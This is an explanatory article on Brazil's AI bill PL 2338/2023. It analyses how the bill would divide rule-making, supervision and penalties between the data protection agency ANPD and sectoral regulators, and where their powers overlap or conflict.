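# How Brazil's AI Bill Divides Oversight Between the ANPD and Sectoral Regulators

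## The bill, the SIA and the regulators it brings together

Bill 2338/2023 (PL 2338/2023, for *projeto de lei*) is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. The Senate approved it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has not yet voted on it. The bill would place duties on whoever develops, distributes or uses an AI system, and leave enforcement to existing regulators. These regulators would form a network called the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA, from its Portuguese name). The data protection agency, the ANPD, would coordinate the network, and bodies such as Anatel in telecommunications and Anvisa in health products would supervise AI in their own markets.

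The bill's duties increase with a system's risk, which depends mostly on its purpose. Senator Eduardo Gomes redrafted the bill as the Senate's rapporteur, the member who reports on a bill and proposes changes. His *Complementação de Voto*, the last committee version before the Senate's vote, bans some uses outright, including autonomous weapons and systems that assess people's personality or past behaviour to predict crime. It also bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as the search for missing persons. Twelve further purposes count as high-risk, including the safety of electricity and water networks, the selection of students and job candidates, help with medical diagnosis, and decisions on who may receive essential services. A system is not considered high-risk if it performs only an intermediate step that does not influence the outcome.

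People affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the result and request human review. The developer or the organisation using the system would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, an analysis of its effects on fundamental rights, before putting it on the market. With any other AI system, people would keep only the rights to know that they are dealing with AI, to privacy, and to protection from unlawful discrimination. Separate duties would apply to general-purpose and generative systems that pose systemic risk. The law would not apply to purely private use, to systems solely for national defence, or to most research before a product reaches the market.

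Regulators could add to the high-risk list later. Gomes defended the open list by arguing that a fixed one would become outdated and give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses were not on it. The same version removed the AI systems of internet applications from the list because the entry was too generic. The criteria for adding new uses still included risk to "information integrity" and free expression, so regulators could later put these systems back on the list.

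### From the jurists' draft to the Chamber

The bill began with a commission of jurists that the Senate had set up to draft a single text on AI. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced the resulting bill in 2023. According to the federal audit court, Tribunal de Contas da União (2024), the bill drew on the European Union's proposed AI law and took its rights-based approach from Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD. The 2023 bill already provided for a central competent authority but did not name it.

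In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee to examine the jurists' proposal and related bills, according to Gomes's committee report of June 2024. Gomes presented a preliminary text on 24 April 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 15ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). That draft still left the executive to designate the coordinator, but the consolidated draft of 18 June put the ANPD, which had campaigned for the role, in charge of the SIA, as DataGuidance's *Brazil* reported at the time. Further versions followed in July, November and December. The plenary approved a substitute text on 10 December 2024, and Senado Federal records show that seven other AI bills were archived as a result.

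Progress in the Chamber has been much slower. In December 2025 the executive sent Congress its own bill, which sets out the SIA anew. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. According to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026), he did so because the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished the report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. The Senate's position matters because a bill that the Chamber amends goes back to the Senate. By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that on 1 October the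 bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

The bill did not advance after the elections, and by early December 2026 there had been neither a vote nor a report from Ribeiro. On 23 November the political columnist Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, described the bill as stalled and blamed a group of deputies aligned with the large technology platforms. According to the column, the platforms' strategy is to delay the vote for as long as possible and then remove the text's substance, leaving the hard questions to later regulation. This is one columnist's interpretation, and the procedural reasons Motta gave in June could explain part of the delay instead.

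### Who belongs to the SIA

Under article 45 the SIA has four kinds of member:

- the ANPD, as competent authority and coordinator;
- the sectoral authorities;
- the Permanent Council for Regulatory Cooperation on AI (Cria), which the ANPD coordinates;
- a committee of AI experts and scientists (Cecia).

The article does not name the sectoral authorities, which a later act of the federal executive would list. The definitions imply that Anatel, the Central Bank, Anvisa and Aneel would be members, but that act would still need to confirm it. All the members are public bodies or organs of the system. One senator proposed adding three representatives of business confederations, but Gomes rejected the amendment because the SIA exists to coordinate public bodies, not to represent interests.

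Article 4 defines the *competent authority* (item IX) as an entity of the federal administration, with technical and decision-making autonomy, that coordinates the SIA. It defines a *sectoral authority* (item XXVI) as a body of the federal executive that regulates a specific sector of economic or governmental activity under its own legal powers. The second term therefore excludes state and municipal regulators, even when they supervise a service listed among the high-risk uses, such as water supply.

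The *SIA* (item X) is a "regulatory ecosystem" that the competent authority coordinates. Its main purpose is to secure cooperation and consistency among the regulators, without hierarchical subordination between them. In Brazilian administrative law, a hierarchical superior can give orders to a subordinate body and can review or annul its decisions. The ANPD would have no such power over Anvisa or the Central Bank. A company that lost a case before Anvisa could not appeal to the ANPD, and the ANPD could not instruct Anvisa to decide differently. The members would still not be equal in every respect, because the ANPD would issue general rules that the sectoral authorities must observe.

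### The ANPD and four sectoral regulators

The ANPD is the youngest of the five bodies. It started work in 2020 as an organ of the Presidency of the Republic, to enforce the LGPD, the 2018 data protection law. A 2022 law gave it a separate legal personality. In September 2025 the federal government converted it into a regulatory agency through Provisional Measure 1,317 and changed "Authority" in its name to "Agency". The Senate text predates the change and uses the former name.

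The ANPD's existing powers already reach AI in every sector. Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, including decisions about their credit. That breadth is an argument for making the ANPD the coordinator, but it also means the ANPD would keep acting in areas that other regulators oversee.

Anatel, Aneel and Anvisa share one legal model. Each is a federal agency with its own founding statute, and the Agencies Law of 2019 (Law 13,848) guarantees all three freedom from hierarchical subordination and decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy. The president nominates their directors, and the Senate confirms them. Directors serve fixed five-year terms, and the government cannot dismiss them at will.

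**Anatel**, the telecommunications regulator, oversees telephone and broadband services and the radio spectrum, and approves equipment. Its cybersecurity regulation, Resolution 740 of 2020, requires operators to maintain a security policy, choose suppliers that also have one, and notify the agency of significant incidents. The regulation covers AI systems that help run a network just as it covers any other software there. The AI bill exempts services that only store or carry the data AI systems use, so it would not apply to an operator when it carries a chatbot's traffic, but it would apply when the operator uses AI to decide which customers to accept.

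**Aneel** does the same job for electricity generation, transmission, distribution and sale. Normative Resolution 964 of 2021 requires electricity companies to adopt a cybersecurity policy and report the most serious incidents. It too covers AI only as one kind of software among others. The bill would give Aneel a more specific task, because it lists as high-risk AI that acts as a safety component of the electricity grid when a failure could injure people and interrupt the service.

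**Anvisa** controls medicines, medical devices, food and other products that affect health, and of the four regulators it has the rule closest to AI regulation. Resolution RDC 657 of 2022 covers software as a medical device, which is software that performs a medical function by itself, such as reading a scan for signs of disease. The maker must notify Anvisa of the product or register it, depending on its risk class. The resolution does not cover software for general well-being or hospital administration. An AI tool that ranks patients for a hospital bed could therefore raise serious questions under the AI bill even though Anvisa's existing rule may not cover it.

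**The Central Bank** supervises banks, payment institutions and much of the rest of the financial system. Its independence has a stronger legal basis. Complementary Law 179 of 2021 frees it from ties to any ministry and gives its president and directors fixed four-year terms. Passing a complementary law requires an absolute majority in each house of Congress. PL 2338 is an ordinary bill, so it would be a weak instrument for placing the Central Bank under another agency, even if its drafters had wanted to.

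Resolution 4,893 of 2021, which the National Monetary Council issued and the Central Bank enforces, sets conditions for banks that hire outside companies for data processing and cloud services, so it covers AI models that a bank runs on another company's servers. It is less clear whether a bank's credit decisions would be high-risk under the bill, because the bill's list of high-risk uses includes access to private services "considered essential" but does not mention credit.

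The four regulators would bring unequal experience to the SIA. Anvisa already examines whether diagnostic software is fit for sale. The three cybersecurity rules concern the protection of systems and data. They have little to do with whether a model's decisions are accurate or fair, which is the focus of most of the bill's high-risk duties.

### Why a network and not one agency

The Senate's drafters and the lawyers who later defended the design gave different reasons for it. Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress, reported on the eve of the committee's vote that Gomes had chosen decentralised regulation to spare the sector the bureaucracy that a centralising agency might bring. The fullest argument based on regulators' expertise is in a legal opinion that Data Privacy Brasil, a data protection organisation, commissioned after the Senate had voted. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação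 regulatória no PL 2.338*, Palma (2025) argues that a "super agency" for AI would be unworkable because the uses of AI differ too much, from monitoring dams to analysing clinical tests and controlling highway traffic. Palma says no single body could have the technical knowledge or the budget to regulate all of these well, whereas each already has a regulator that knows the companies and their practices.

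Palma adds that techniques change quickly, and that a regulator in regular contact with a market will notice the change sooner than a distant central authority. Such a regulator can also negotiate solutions with the companies that hold most of the relevant information. The opinion also warns that a single agency might be captured by the companies it regulates and come to serve their interests.

The argument about knowledge is the strongest of these, because a new AI agency would be worse informed than the existing regulators. It would have to learn medicine, banking and power engineering from the start, or ask those regulators. But a regulator that knows the electricity market may not know how a machine-learning model fails, so all five regulators would have to find specialists who do. The argument about capture could equally support the opposite conclusion, since an agency that deals with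 a single industry has fewer outside interests to balance that industry's pressure.

In Palma's view, a network of regulators works only if one dedicated authority coordinates it, ensures a minimum of uniformity and covers activities that have no regulator of their own. A single agency could settle most of its disagreements internally, but in the SIA two independent bodies may both have a legal claim to regulate the same system. A diagnostic tool, for example, is a medical device for Anvisa and a use of sensitive personal data for the ANPD. A developer that sells one model to hospitals, banks and power companies might have to satisfy a different regulator for each customer. The bill's first response is to divide the work: the ANPD sets general rules, sectoral authorities set specific ones, and the ANPD also covers areas that have no sectoral regulator.

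## Who makes which rules: general, sectoral and residual powers

Articles 46 and 48 set out this division between general and specific rules. For example, the ANPD would set the deadline for a bank or hospital to explain a high-risk system's decision, while Anvisa would decide how reliably a program must detect tumours before its maker may sell it.

Article 46 gives the ANPD two rule-making powers. Under Item II, the ANPD issues binding rules "in collaboration" with the other SIA members on three subjects: the information that organisations must publish about their use of AI, the procedure for algorithmic impact assessments, and the reporting of serious incidents. Item III is wider and has fewer conditions. It covers "general rules on AI", with no list of subjects and no duty to collaborate, and adds only that the ANPD supports the sectoral bodies, which write the specific rules.

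Article 48 lets the sectoral authorities regulate, supervise and punish, but only within the fields that existing law assigns to them. Aneel could therefore make rules for AI in the electricity sector, but would gain no authority over companies it does not regulate today.

### How a use gets onto the high-risk list

The high-risk list determines whether a company must do an impact assessment and whether people can demand human review. Article 14 lists the high-risk purposes broadly, and article 16 divides responsibility for defining them precisely.

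The process begins with public participation and a regulatory impact analysis, a study of a proposed rule's likely effects. This would change the agencies' practice. Palma cites a survey by the law school FGV Direito Rio, which found that federal agencies had issued 50.1% of their rules without such an analysis.

The sectoral authority then lists which uses in its market count as high-risk and which do not, within the purposes in article 14. For each new classification, it must state the legal consequences, consider the practical difficulties for companies and allow a transition period. A company that disagrees can send the authority a petition with its own preliminary assessment of the system's risk. Palma would replace the petition with an appeal that suspends the classification until the authority decides. That would protect companies from mistaken classifications, but it would free a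 dangerous system from the high-risk duties in the meantime.

Once a use is on the list, the developer sends its impact assessment to the sectoral authority for analysis. The ANPD has a smaller role under article 16. It issues general guidance on how AI affects fundamental rights and publishes a consolidated list of everything the sectoral authorities have classified as high-risk. Article 16 does not let the ANPD remove an entry, although under article 12 it could reclassify an individual system after hearing the company.

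Sectoral authorities have a "prevalent" say on the "technical and specific aspects" of AI in the markets they regulate. If ANPD guidance and an Anvisa rule conflicted on such a point, Anvisa's rule should apply. But some technical points also concern fundamental rights. For example, the overall error rate of a diagnostic program is a technical matter, but how much that rate should be allowed to differ between Black and white patients is also a question of discrimination, on which the ANPD can issue guidance.

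The sectoral authorities gained part of this position through late changes in the Senate. In the version of 28 November 2024, Gomes gave them more influence over preliminary assessments, incident reports and the register of high-risk systems. He rejected an amendment that would have delegated the impact analysis for high-risk classification to them, because he thought the text already gave them a more prominent role.

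### Four kinds of power

Palma sorts the powers in the bill into four kinds, according to how the ANPD and the sectoral authorities share them:

- Reserved powers belong to one side only. The ANPD alone sets the procedure for the right to an explanation (art. 7), and the sectoral authorities alone draw up the lists under article 16.
- Common powers belong to both sides, and each can act without the other. Both can accredit the organisations that check companies' compliance (art. 34), and both can run regulatory sandboxes, which are time-limited trials under relaxed rules (arts. 55 and 56).
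- Powers "in collaboration" belong to the ANPD, which involves the other SIA members before it decides. It uses them to reclassify a system (art. 12) or to simplify the duties on general-purpose AI (art. 33). In Palma's reading the other members can give an opinion but cannot block the decision.
- Joint powers require all the authorities concerned to agree. They cover joint investigations of high-risk systems (art. 51) and guidelines on AI's effects on workers (art. 58).

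Common powers could lead regulators to compete. If the ANPD and a sectoral authority offered sandboxes on different terms, companies could choose whichever suited them. Palma would therefore limit the ANPD to sandbox trials that involve high or systemic risk, systems used across sectors, or activities without a regulator. She would also let the ANPD run a trial whenever it wanted to inform its general rules, but that exception could cover almost any trial.

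### What counts as a general rule

A more serious problem is that the bill does not define "general rules". Palma considers the power in article 46, III unlimited as drafted. She warns that the ANPD could interpret it very broadly and regulate some matters completely, including those that the bill reserves to the sectoral authorities or that the ANPD should share with them.

The word "general" has two possible meanings. A rule can be general because it applies to every sector, or because it leaves the details to others. If the ANPD required every impact assessment to use one particular statistical test for bias, the rule would be general in the first sense but not the second, because it would settle a technical question for Anvisa and the Central Bank.

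Palma's solution is to rewrite item III so that the ANPD could issue general rules only for four purposes:

- cases for which a law expressly provides;
- the exercise of the rights in the bill;
- safeguards against systemic risk and other emergencies;
- the coordination of the SIA.

This would stop the ANPD from regulating purely technical matters, such as the accuracy of the forecasts that a power company uses to buy electricity. It would not stop the rule on bias tests, which the ANPD could defend under the second purpose because Palma counts protection from discrimination among the rights that may need uniform treatment. Her limit restricts the subjects of general rules but not their level of detail, so sectoral authorities could still lose power to very detailed rules.

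### The residual regulator

Many businesses, such as shops, restaurants and most software companies, have no sectoral regulator. Article 47 would make the ANPD the "residual regulator" for the development, implementation and use of AI in such economic activities, with full power to make rules, regulate, supervise and punish.

The ANPD has residual power only over activities that have no sectoral regulator. It could not take over the electricity sector just because Aneel, the electricity regulator, had never written a rule on AI. Gomes confirmed this reading when he wrote that the ANPD acts as residual regulator only where an activity has no defined sectoral authority.

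Where article 47 applies, there is no other authority to review or command, so the residual regulator is neither an appeal body nor a superior regulator. Palma at one point describes the residual role more broadly, as including urgent measures to protect rights anywhere in the system. The ANPD would have that kind of power under article 50, which covers preventive measures, rather than under article 47.

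Three senators proposed deleting article 47. Two of them, Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus, objected that the draft contained the same power twice, in articles 46 and 47, and that it concentrated too much power in the ANPD. Gomes replied that the clause filled a gap and did not overlap with anyone's powers. He did not address the concentration of power in that reply. The text Palma later analysed contains the power only in article 47, so the duplication complaint no longer applies. In unregulated industries, the ANPD alone would write the rules, investigate and punish. Anatel and Anvisa already do all three in their own sectors, so the ANPD's role is unusual for its breadth.

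Palma supports the power but objects to the term "residual regulator", which is not established in Brazilian public law and which she fears could cause doubts about interpretation. She points out that reformers usually give a new institution a familiar legal label, as they did when they classed the regulatory agencies as *autarquias*, an existing type of public body. The objection is sound but minor, because article 47 lists the powers the term covers and would work equally well without it.

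Article 47 does not require the "specific sectoral regulator" to be federal or to belong to the SIA. A municipal agency that supervises water supply could therefore be enough to exclude the ANPD, even though the bill gives that agency no powers over AI. The federal executive could reduce this problem by including a federal body for each such service in its list of SIA members, but the list could not change the wording of article 47.

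### Whether the ANPD could do the work

Palma's main concern about article 47 is the workload it would give the ANPD, which would have to cover every economic activity in the country that has no regulator, including activities that do not yet exist. She warns that the ANPD could lack the capacity to supervise an industry it formally regulates, leaving that industry unregulated in practice.

The ANPD would do the residual work in addition to handling data protection, the general rules, the consolidated list, a public database of high-risk systems and a channel for anonymous complaints. The sectoral authorities would have an easier task because they could add AI to the procedures they already use. Palma expects the law to disrupt the ANPD but not the sectoral authorities.

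The bill's focus on risk would reduce the ANPD's burden. Most of the AI that a shop uses, such as stock forecasts and product recommendations, would probably not be high-risk, so the ANPD would have few duties to check. But hiring tools are on the high-risk list, and employers in every unregulated industry can use them.

Palma suggests that the ANPD could help create new regulators, for example by training existing public bodies or encouraging municipalities to form joint agencies. Her model is a consortium in the Paraíba Valley that handles environmental licensing for its member municipalities. This would bring little relief at first because, as she notes, a new regulator needs legislation, a budget and staff. Article 47 could also weaken the incentive to create one, since the ANPD would already be responsible for the industry. But without the article, a government could free an industry's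 AI from oversight by abolishing that industry's regulator.

Another option is to let industry regulate itself. In April 2024, public-law researchers at FGV proposed an early form of article 47 that covered only rule-making and excluded activities that had a self-regulatory body. Palma would restore that exclusion for associations that the ANPD authorises and supervises. The ANPD would then supervise fewer companies directly. But Palma sees a risk of capture in a single AI agency, and that risk would be greater in an association run by the companies it regulates.

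### General-purpose AI

General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, do not belong to any one market. The developer of a system that poses systemic risk must document its tests and any remaining risks, and publish a summary of its training data. The developer can follow a code of good practice to show that it complies.

Under Article 33, only the ANPD can approve codes of conduct and self-regulation for general-purpose AI. Sectoral authorities approve the codes for their own markets and inform the ANPD. Approving a code gives an authority a large say in what counts as adequate testing and documentation.

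The ANPD's power to supervise developers of AI models would come from article 47, because no sectoral regulator oversees model development. Article 33 does not give the ANPD a separate power to supervise them. If a bank substantially modified a general-purpose model or changed its purpose, the bank would become the developer of the resulting system. The Central Bank would then supervise that system, and the ANPD would remain responsible for the original model.

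### Four systems under the articles

The table applies these articles to four systems, using the high-risk list in Gomes's last committee version. The ANPD's general rules would apply to all four.

| System | High-risk under article 14? | Who writes the specific rules, supervises and punishes |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit model | Yes, if credit is an "essential" service | Central Bank |
| Diagnostic software | Yes, if it poses a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity | Anvisa |
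| A grid-control system | Yes, if it is a safety component and meets further conditions | Aneel |
| A retailer's CV-screening tool | Yes, if it influences the outcome | ANPD, as residual regulator |

The penalties range from a warning to suspension of the system. Fines can reach R$50 million per infringement or, for a company, 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil. The ANPD would write the procedure for imposing penalties and could audit high-risk systems in any sector.

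The Central Bank would decide, through its list under article 16, whether credit is an essential service, and therefore how much of the law applies to the banks it supervises. If it left credit off the list, borrowers would lose the bill's right to human review but keep their right under the LGPD to request a review of automated decisions. The National Monetary Council, which issues many of the rules that the Central Bank enforces, might also need a place on the executive's list of SIA members. A shop that sells on instalments with its own money is not a bank, so the ANPD would probably supervise its credit model.

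For diagnostic software, Anvisa would specify which uses count as high-risk. The developer would send Anvisa the impact assessment and report serious incidents to it, and Anvisa could order corrective measures. Anvisa already regulates software as a medical device, so it clearly has authority over the developer. Its authority over a hospital that uses the software badly is less certain, because Anvisa can enforce the bill's duties on users only as far as its existing powers over hospitals extend.

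For the grid-control system to be high-risk, article 14 requires a risk to people and to the service, and a safety component that is decisive for the outcome. The article also contains the words "unlawfully or abusively", so on a literal reading, a system that caused a blackout through an ordinary malfunction might not be high-risk. Aneel could resolve this doubt in its list. A system that only forecasts demand would fall outside this entry because it is not a safety component. An electricity company that provides a public service would also have to record who used a high-risk system and for what purpose, as a public body must.

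Article 14 lists the screening and filtering of job candidates as a high-risk use. A retailer's CV-screening tool would therefore be high-risk if it ranks applicants, but not if it only converts their files to a common format. Retail has no sectoral regulator, and the Ministry of Labour is unlikely to count as one, because article 58 mentions it separately from the sectoral authorities. The ANPD would therefore write both the general and the specific rules, receive the impact assessment, supervise the retailer and punish violations.

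If a bank bought the same tool, it would be less clear which authority was responsible. The Central Bank supervises banks, but its powers concern the financial system, not recruitment. The ANPD's residual power under Article 47 may not apply either, because banking has its own regulator. The Central Bank and the ANPD could then both decline the case or both claim it.

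## Overlapping powers, conflicts and the duty to coordinate

Brazilian lawyers call it a positive conflict of competence when two authorities both claim a matter, and a negative conflict when each says it belongs to the other. A bank's recruitment tool could lead to either. A positive conflict mostly hurts the company, which may receive contradictory orders or have to defend itself in several proceedings over the same facts. Palma finds these problems most evident in cases about penalties. In a negative conflict, no authority takes up the complaints of people the system has harmed, so they are the ones who mostly suffer.

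In industries that have a regulator, several articles give the ANPD and the sectoral authority powers over the same subject. Gomes assured senators that powers did not overlap, but he was defending the ANPD's role in industries without a regulator.

### Where the articles collide

| Subject | Powers of the ANPD | Powers of a sectoral authority |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Set general criteria and update intervals (art. 25, §5; art. 26); decide when a simplified version is enough (art. 26) | Regulate criteria and update intervals (art. 25, §6); decide when to relax the duty (art. 25, §4) |
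| Serious incidents | Issue binding rules on reporting procedures (art. 46, II, c) | Set the deadline and the threshold, receive reports and order corrective measures (art. 42) |
| Risk classification | Reclassify a system (art. 12, §4) | List the high-risk uses in its market (art. 16, II) |
| Sandboxes | Run trials and waive its own rules (arts. 55 and 56) | Run trials and waive its own rules (arts. 55 and 56) |
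| Penalties | Write the procedure and criteria; impose preventive measures (art. 50) | Punish companies in its sector (art. 48, I) |

The rules on impact assessments overlap the most. Suppose the ANPD required companies to update their assessments every year, and the Central Bank required updates for credit models only every three years. A bank could comply with both by updating every year, so the ANPD's stricter schedule would apply in practice, even if the Central Bank had good reasons for the longer interval.

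Palma defines a reserved power as one that excludes the other side. She lists paragraph 5 of article 25 among the powers reserved to the ANPD and paragraph 6 among those reserved to the sectoral authorities, yet both paragraphs cover update intervals. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) argues that article 25 contradicts the ANPD's power under article 46 to set requirements for the assessment. It warns that a sectoral authority might have to rewrite its rules once the ANPD published general ones. Article 26 allows for sectoral rules to come first, because it requires the ANPD to consider any existing ones.

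The articles on serious incidents fit together better. The ANPD could prescribe the form of a report, while the sectoral authority decided which incidents are serious and how quickly companies must report them. The greater danger here is that a sectoral authority never makes those decisions. Under article 42, companies have to report only after the authority has set the deadline and the criteria for seriousness. Until then, no company in its market would have to report, and an ANPD rule on procedure might not be enough to change that.

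In risk classification, the sectoral authority decides on types of use and the ANPD on individual systems. If Aneel listed demand forecasting as not high-risk, the ANPD could reasonably reclassify one company's forecasting system because the company also uses it to choose which neighbourhoods lose power first. But nothing in article 12 would stop the ANPD from reclassifying one company after another until Aneel's list had little effect. In Palma's reading, a reclassification applies only to the future, so a company would at least not have to answer for the period when it relied on the list.

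In a sandbox, each authority can waive only the rules within its own jurisdiction. A bank in a Central Bank trial would therefore still have to follow the ANPD's general rules unless the ANPD joined the trial. Article 46 requires that the ANPD be told about sectoral trials and lets it comment on them, but does not require that sectoral authorities be told about the ANPD's own trials.

Article 50 has the ANPD write the procedure and criteria for penalizing infringements of the whole law, which seems to include cases that other agencies decide. Palma objects that the agencies' founding laws usually let them set their own procedures, and that one code could not be specific enough for every sector. She would either limit the ANPD's code to its own cases or let each authority write one. Either change would protect the agencies' autonomy, but the same violation might then bring a heavier penalty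 for a software maker under Anvisa than for a bank under the Central Bank.

Under article 50, only the ANPD can act before a case is over, including by imposing fines that accrue until the company complies. A sectoral authority can order corrective measures under article 42, but only after an incident. If Anvisa expected a diagnostic program to cause harm, it would have to use its powers under health law or ask the ANPD to act.

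### Whether "prevalent" can be squared with general rules

Article 16 gives sectoral authorities the "prevalent" say on technical matters, but article 48 requires them to observe the ANPD's general rules. Leaving questions about rights to the ANPD and technical questions to the sectoral authorities would not settle cases that involve both, such as tests for bias.

Another way to reconcile the articles is to look at the kind of act the ANPD has issued. Article 16 refers to general guidance on fundamental rights, whereas article 48 refers to general rules. On this reading, a technical rule from Anvisa would prevail over ANPD guidance but yield to an ANPD general rule. Both articles would have some effect, and the ANPD would need formal rule-making to bind Anvisa. The ANPD could still override any sectoral authority that ignored its guidance by turning that guidance into a rule.

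Palma's approach would rule out this solution. She considers both the guidance and general rules binding, so she treats the guidance as another form of general rule and would use a single term for both. This would make the terminology clearer, but "prevalent" would then conflict directly with a binding rule.

### A serious incident at a bank

Suppose a bank updates the AI system that assesses its loan applications. For two days the system rejects almost everyone from certain poor neighbourhoods and shows some applicants other customers' incomes and debts.

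Under article 42 of the AI bill, the bank would report serious violations of fundamental rights to the Central Bank, whether or not the system is high-risk. If the system is high-risk, article 25 also requires the bank to inform the Central Bank immediately of any unexpected and relevant impact on people's rights, and to warn the other companies in the supply chain, such as the developer. Neither article requires a report to the ANPD.

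The LGPD separately requires the bank to notify the ANPD and the affected customers of a security incident that may cause those customers significant risk or harm, and a 2024 ANPD regulation gives it three working days to do so. Article 43 of the bill keeps existing cybersecurity duties in force, so the Central Bank's incident rules would also apply. The ANPD would learn of the leak but perhaps not of the discriminatory rejections, because article 42 does not require the Central Bank to pass on the reports it receives.

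The Central Bank could order the bank to reverse or limit the effects of the incident. The ANPD could also issue orders about the leak under the LGPD, and impose preventive measures under article 50 if it feared irreparable harm. If the Central Bank told the bank to keep all the system's records so that it could reassess the rejected applications, and the ANPD told it to delete some of them, the bank could not obey both.

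Each authority could cite a law in its favour. The Central Bank would cite its "prevalent" say under article 16. The ANPD would cite article 55-K of the LGPD, which gives its powers over personal data precedence over other public bodies' related powers, and article 46 of the bill, which preserves its LGPD powers. The ANPD has the better argument about deleting the data, because that is more a data protection question than a technical question about AI in banking. It has a weaker claim to decide how the bank should reassess the loans.

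The bank could also be fined twice. The Central Bank could punish it under the AI bill for the discriminatory rejections, and the ANPD could punish it under the LGPD for the leak. Under Article 50, the AI bill's penalties do not replace those in the LGPD. Both laws include a limit of R$50 million per infringement, so a fine of that size under each would total R$100 million. Two fines would not necessarily be unfair, because discriminating against applicants and exposing customers' data are different wrongs.

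The harder case is two fines for the leak alone, one for a failure of the AI system's security and one for a data protection violation. Gomes rejected an amendment that, among other changes to the penalties, would have ruled out cumulative penalties for the same conduct. Instead, article 50 requires the authority to consider other administrative penalties already imposed for the same unlawful act, but only if they are final. If the two cases ran at the same time, the first authority to finish would have no penalty to consider, and the second might finish before the first fine became final.

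### The coordination tools and their force

The Cria, the council that the ANPD coordinates, is the bill's standing forum for such problems, but it cannot resolve them. Under article 53, it can produce guidelines, suggest actions to the SIA, carry out studies and hold public debates. Its guidelines come closest to having legal effect under article 25, which requires the ANPD to base its criteria for impact assessments on them. Palma would treat guidelines as recommendations only. Article 53 does not specify who sits on the council or how it votes, so the council might struggle to produce even a recommendation when its members disagree.

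Regulatory agreements under article 46 are more promising because they would commit the authorities that sign them. The ANPD and the Central Bank could agree on a single incident form, a deadline for forwarding reports, and a rule that neither orders a bank to delete records before consulting the other. Palma considers these agreements the main consensual tool in the bill, partly because each can be adapted to the regulator. Anatel, for example, already has the capacity to regulate AI, while a weaker body might need help.

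The agreements are voluntary, and the bill sets no deadline for signing them. They also cannot change how the bill divides powers, because Brazil's law on administrative procedure bars authorities from delegating rule-making, decisions on appeals or their exclusive powers. The ANPD could let the Central Bank collect reports on its behalf, but not write general rules for it.

Articles 49 and 51 provide, in almost the same words, that the authorities "may" investigate high-risk systems jointly, so neither authority can compel the other to take part. A joint investigation would spare the bank from answering the same questions twice, but the articles do not specify who imposes the penalty. Article 49 has the ANPD settle cases together with the sectoral authorities, whereas article 48 lets a sectoral authority settle alone. A bank that settled with the Central Bank would therefore have no assurance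 that the ANPD would also close its case.

The clearest duty concerns Cade, the competition authority. Article 52 requires members of the SIA to send Cade immediately any information from their inspections that may be relevant to competition law. Cade can then order developers to give it access to the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems, to the extent needed to investigate concrete signs of an infringement. If the ANPD found that several banks' credit models were setting interest rates in step, the article would require it to tell Cade but not the Central Bank.

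### What "in collaboration" requires

The bill does not define "in collaboration", the phrase that qualifies several of the ANPD's powers, such as reclassifying a system or issuing binding rules on incident reports. Palma lists the questions this leaves open:

- whether the ANPD can act when the other members are silent or object;
- which members have to take part;
- whether they share responsibility for the decision;
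- which authority a company should name if it challenges the decision in court.

Palma reads the phrase as optional, non-binding consultation. Under this reading, the ANPD could act despite silence or objections, and the decision would remain its own act and responsibility. For practical tasks, such as building the public database of high-risk systems, she reads the phrase more loosely as informal cooperation. Her main reason is that the SIA could hardly function if every member had to approve each decision.

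The bill's wording gives her reading some support, because it uses different words, such as "jointly", where the authorities must act together. Article 10 fits her reading less well, because it requires the ANPD to set guidelines on the exercise of rights "always in formal institutional cooperation" with the sectoral authorities. That sounds like more than an optional comment, although Palma classifies the requirement as one and suggests deleting the article.

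She presents all this as her own interpretation and proposes adding to article 4 a definition of collaboration as any non-binding exchange, formal or informal. Companies could then no longer argue that an ANPD decision was void because Anvisa had not agreed to it. But an informal phone call might satisfy the definition, and a sectoral authority would have little protection if the ANPD consulted it only as a formality. Requiring the ANPD to invite and answer written comments would take some time and give the sectoral authorities more influence, but not a veto.

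### Who would decide a dispute

The Senate text does not name anyone to decide a conflict of competence. Article 16 requires the ANPD to ensure that the law is applied harmoniously, but does not let it overrule a sectoral authority. The ANPD would also be a party to many of the disputes.

General federal law fills part of the gap. Under the Mediation Law of 2015 (Law 13,140), the Attorney General's Office, the federal government's legal service, must try to settle legal disputes between federal bodies. If the bodies cannot agree, the Attorney General decides. This procedure could settle which authority has power over an AI system. It is less suitable for choosing between two technical standards, and it would probably be too slow for a bank facing two contradictory orders. The bank's quickest remedy might be to ask a court to suspend one of them.

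### The proposed remedies

Palma and the other critics disagree about whether the law should prevent conflicts, provide a way to settle them or decide in advance which authority prevails. Under Palma's proposal, which concentrates on prevention, the ANPD would publish a unified agenda of every AI rule that SIA members were preparing. Members could comment when the rulemaking process opened and again when a revised draft appeared after public consultation. Two authorities that found they were working on the same problem could merge their work and issue one rule, as two ministries did in 2023 on sharing utility poles.

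The agenda would probably have exposed the conflicting update intervals before either rule took effect. It would take staff time and cause some delay, and the comments would not bind anyone. It also covers only rules, so it would not help with an incident that had already happened.

Palma's other proposal simplifies the "coordinated decision", which federal law has allowed since 2021. The existing procedure requires at least three authorities and excludes cases about penalties, and she knows of no case in which it has been used. Her version would need only two authorities and the Cria. They would present their positions, debate them, choose the priority questions and record what they agreed, and any later rule would have to include the points of agreement. This process is flexible and needs few resources, but it might not resolve the authorities' disagreements.

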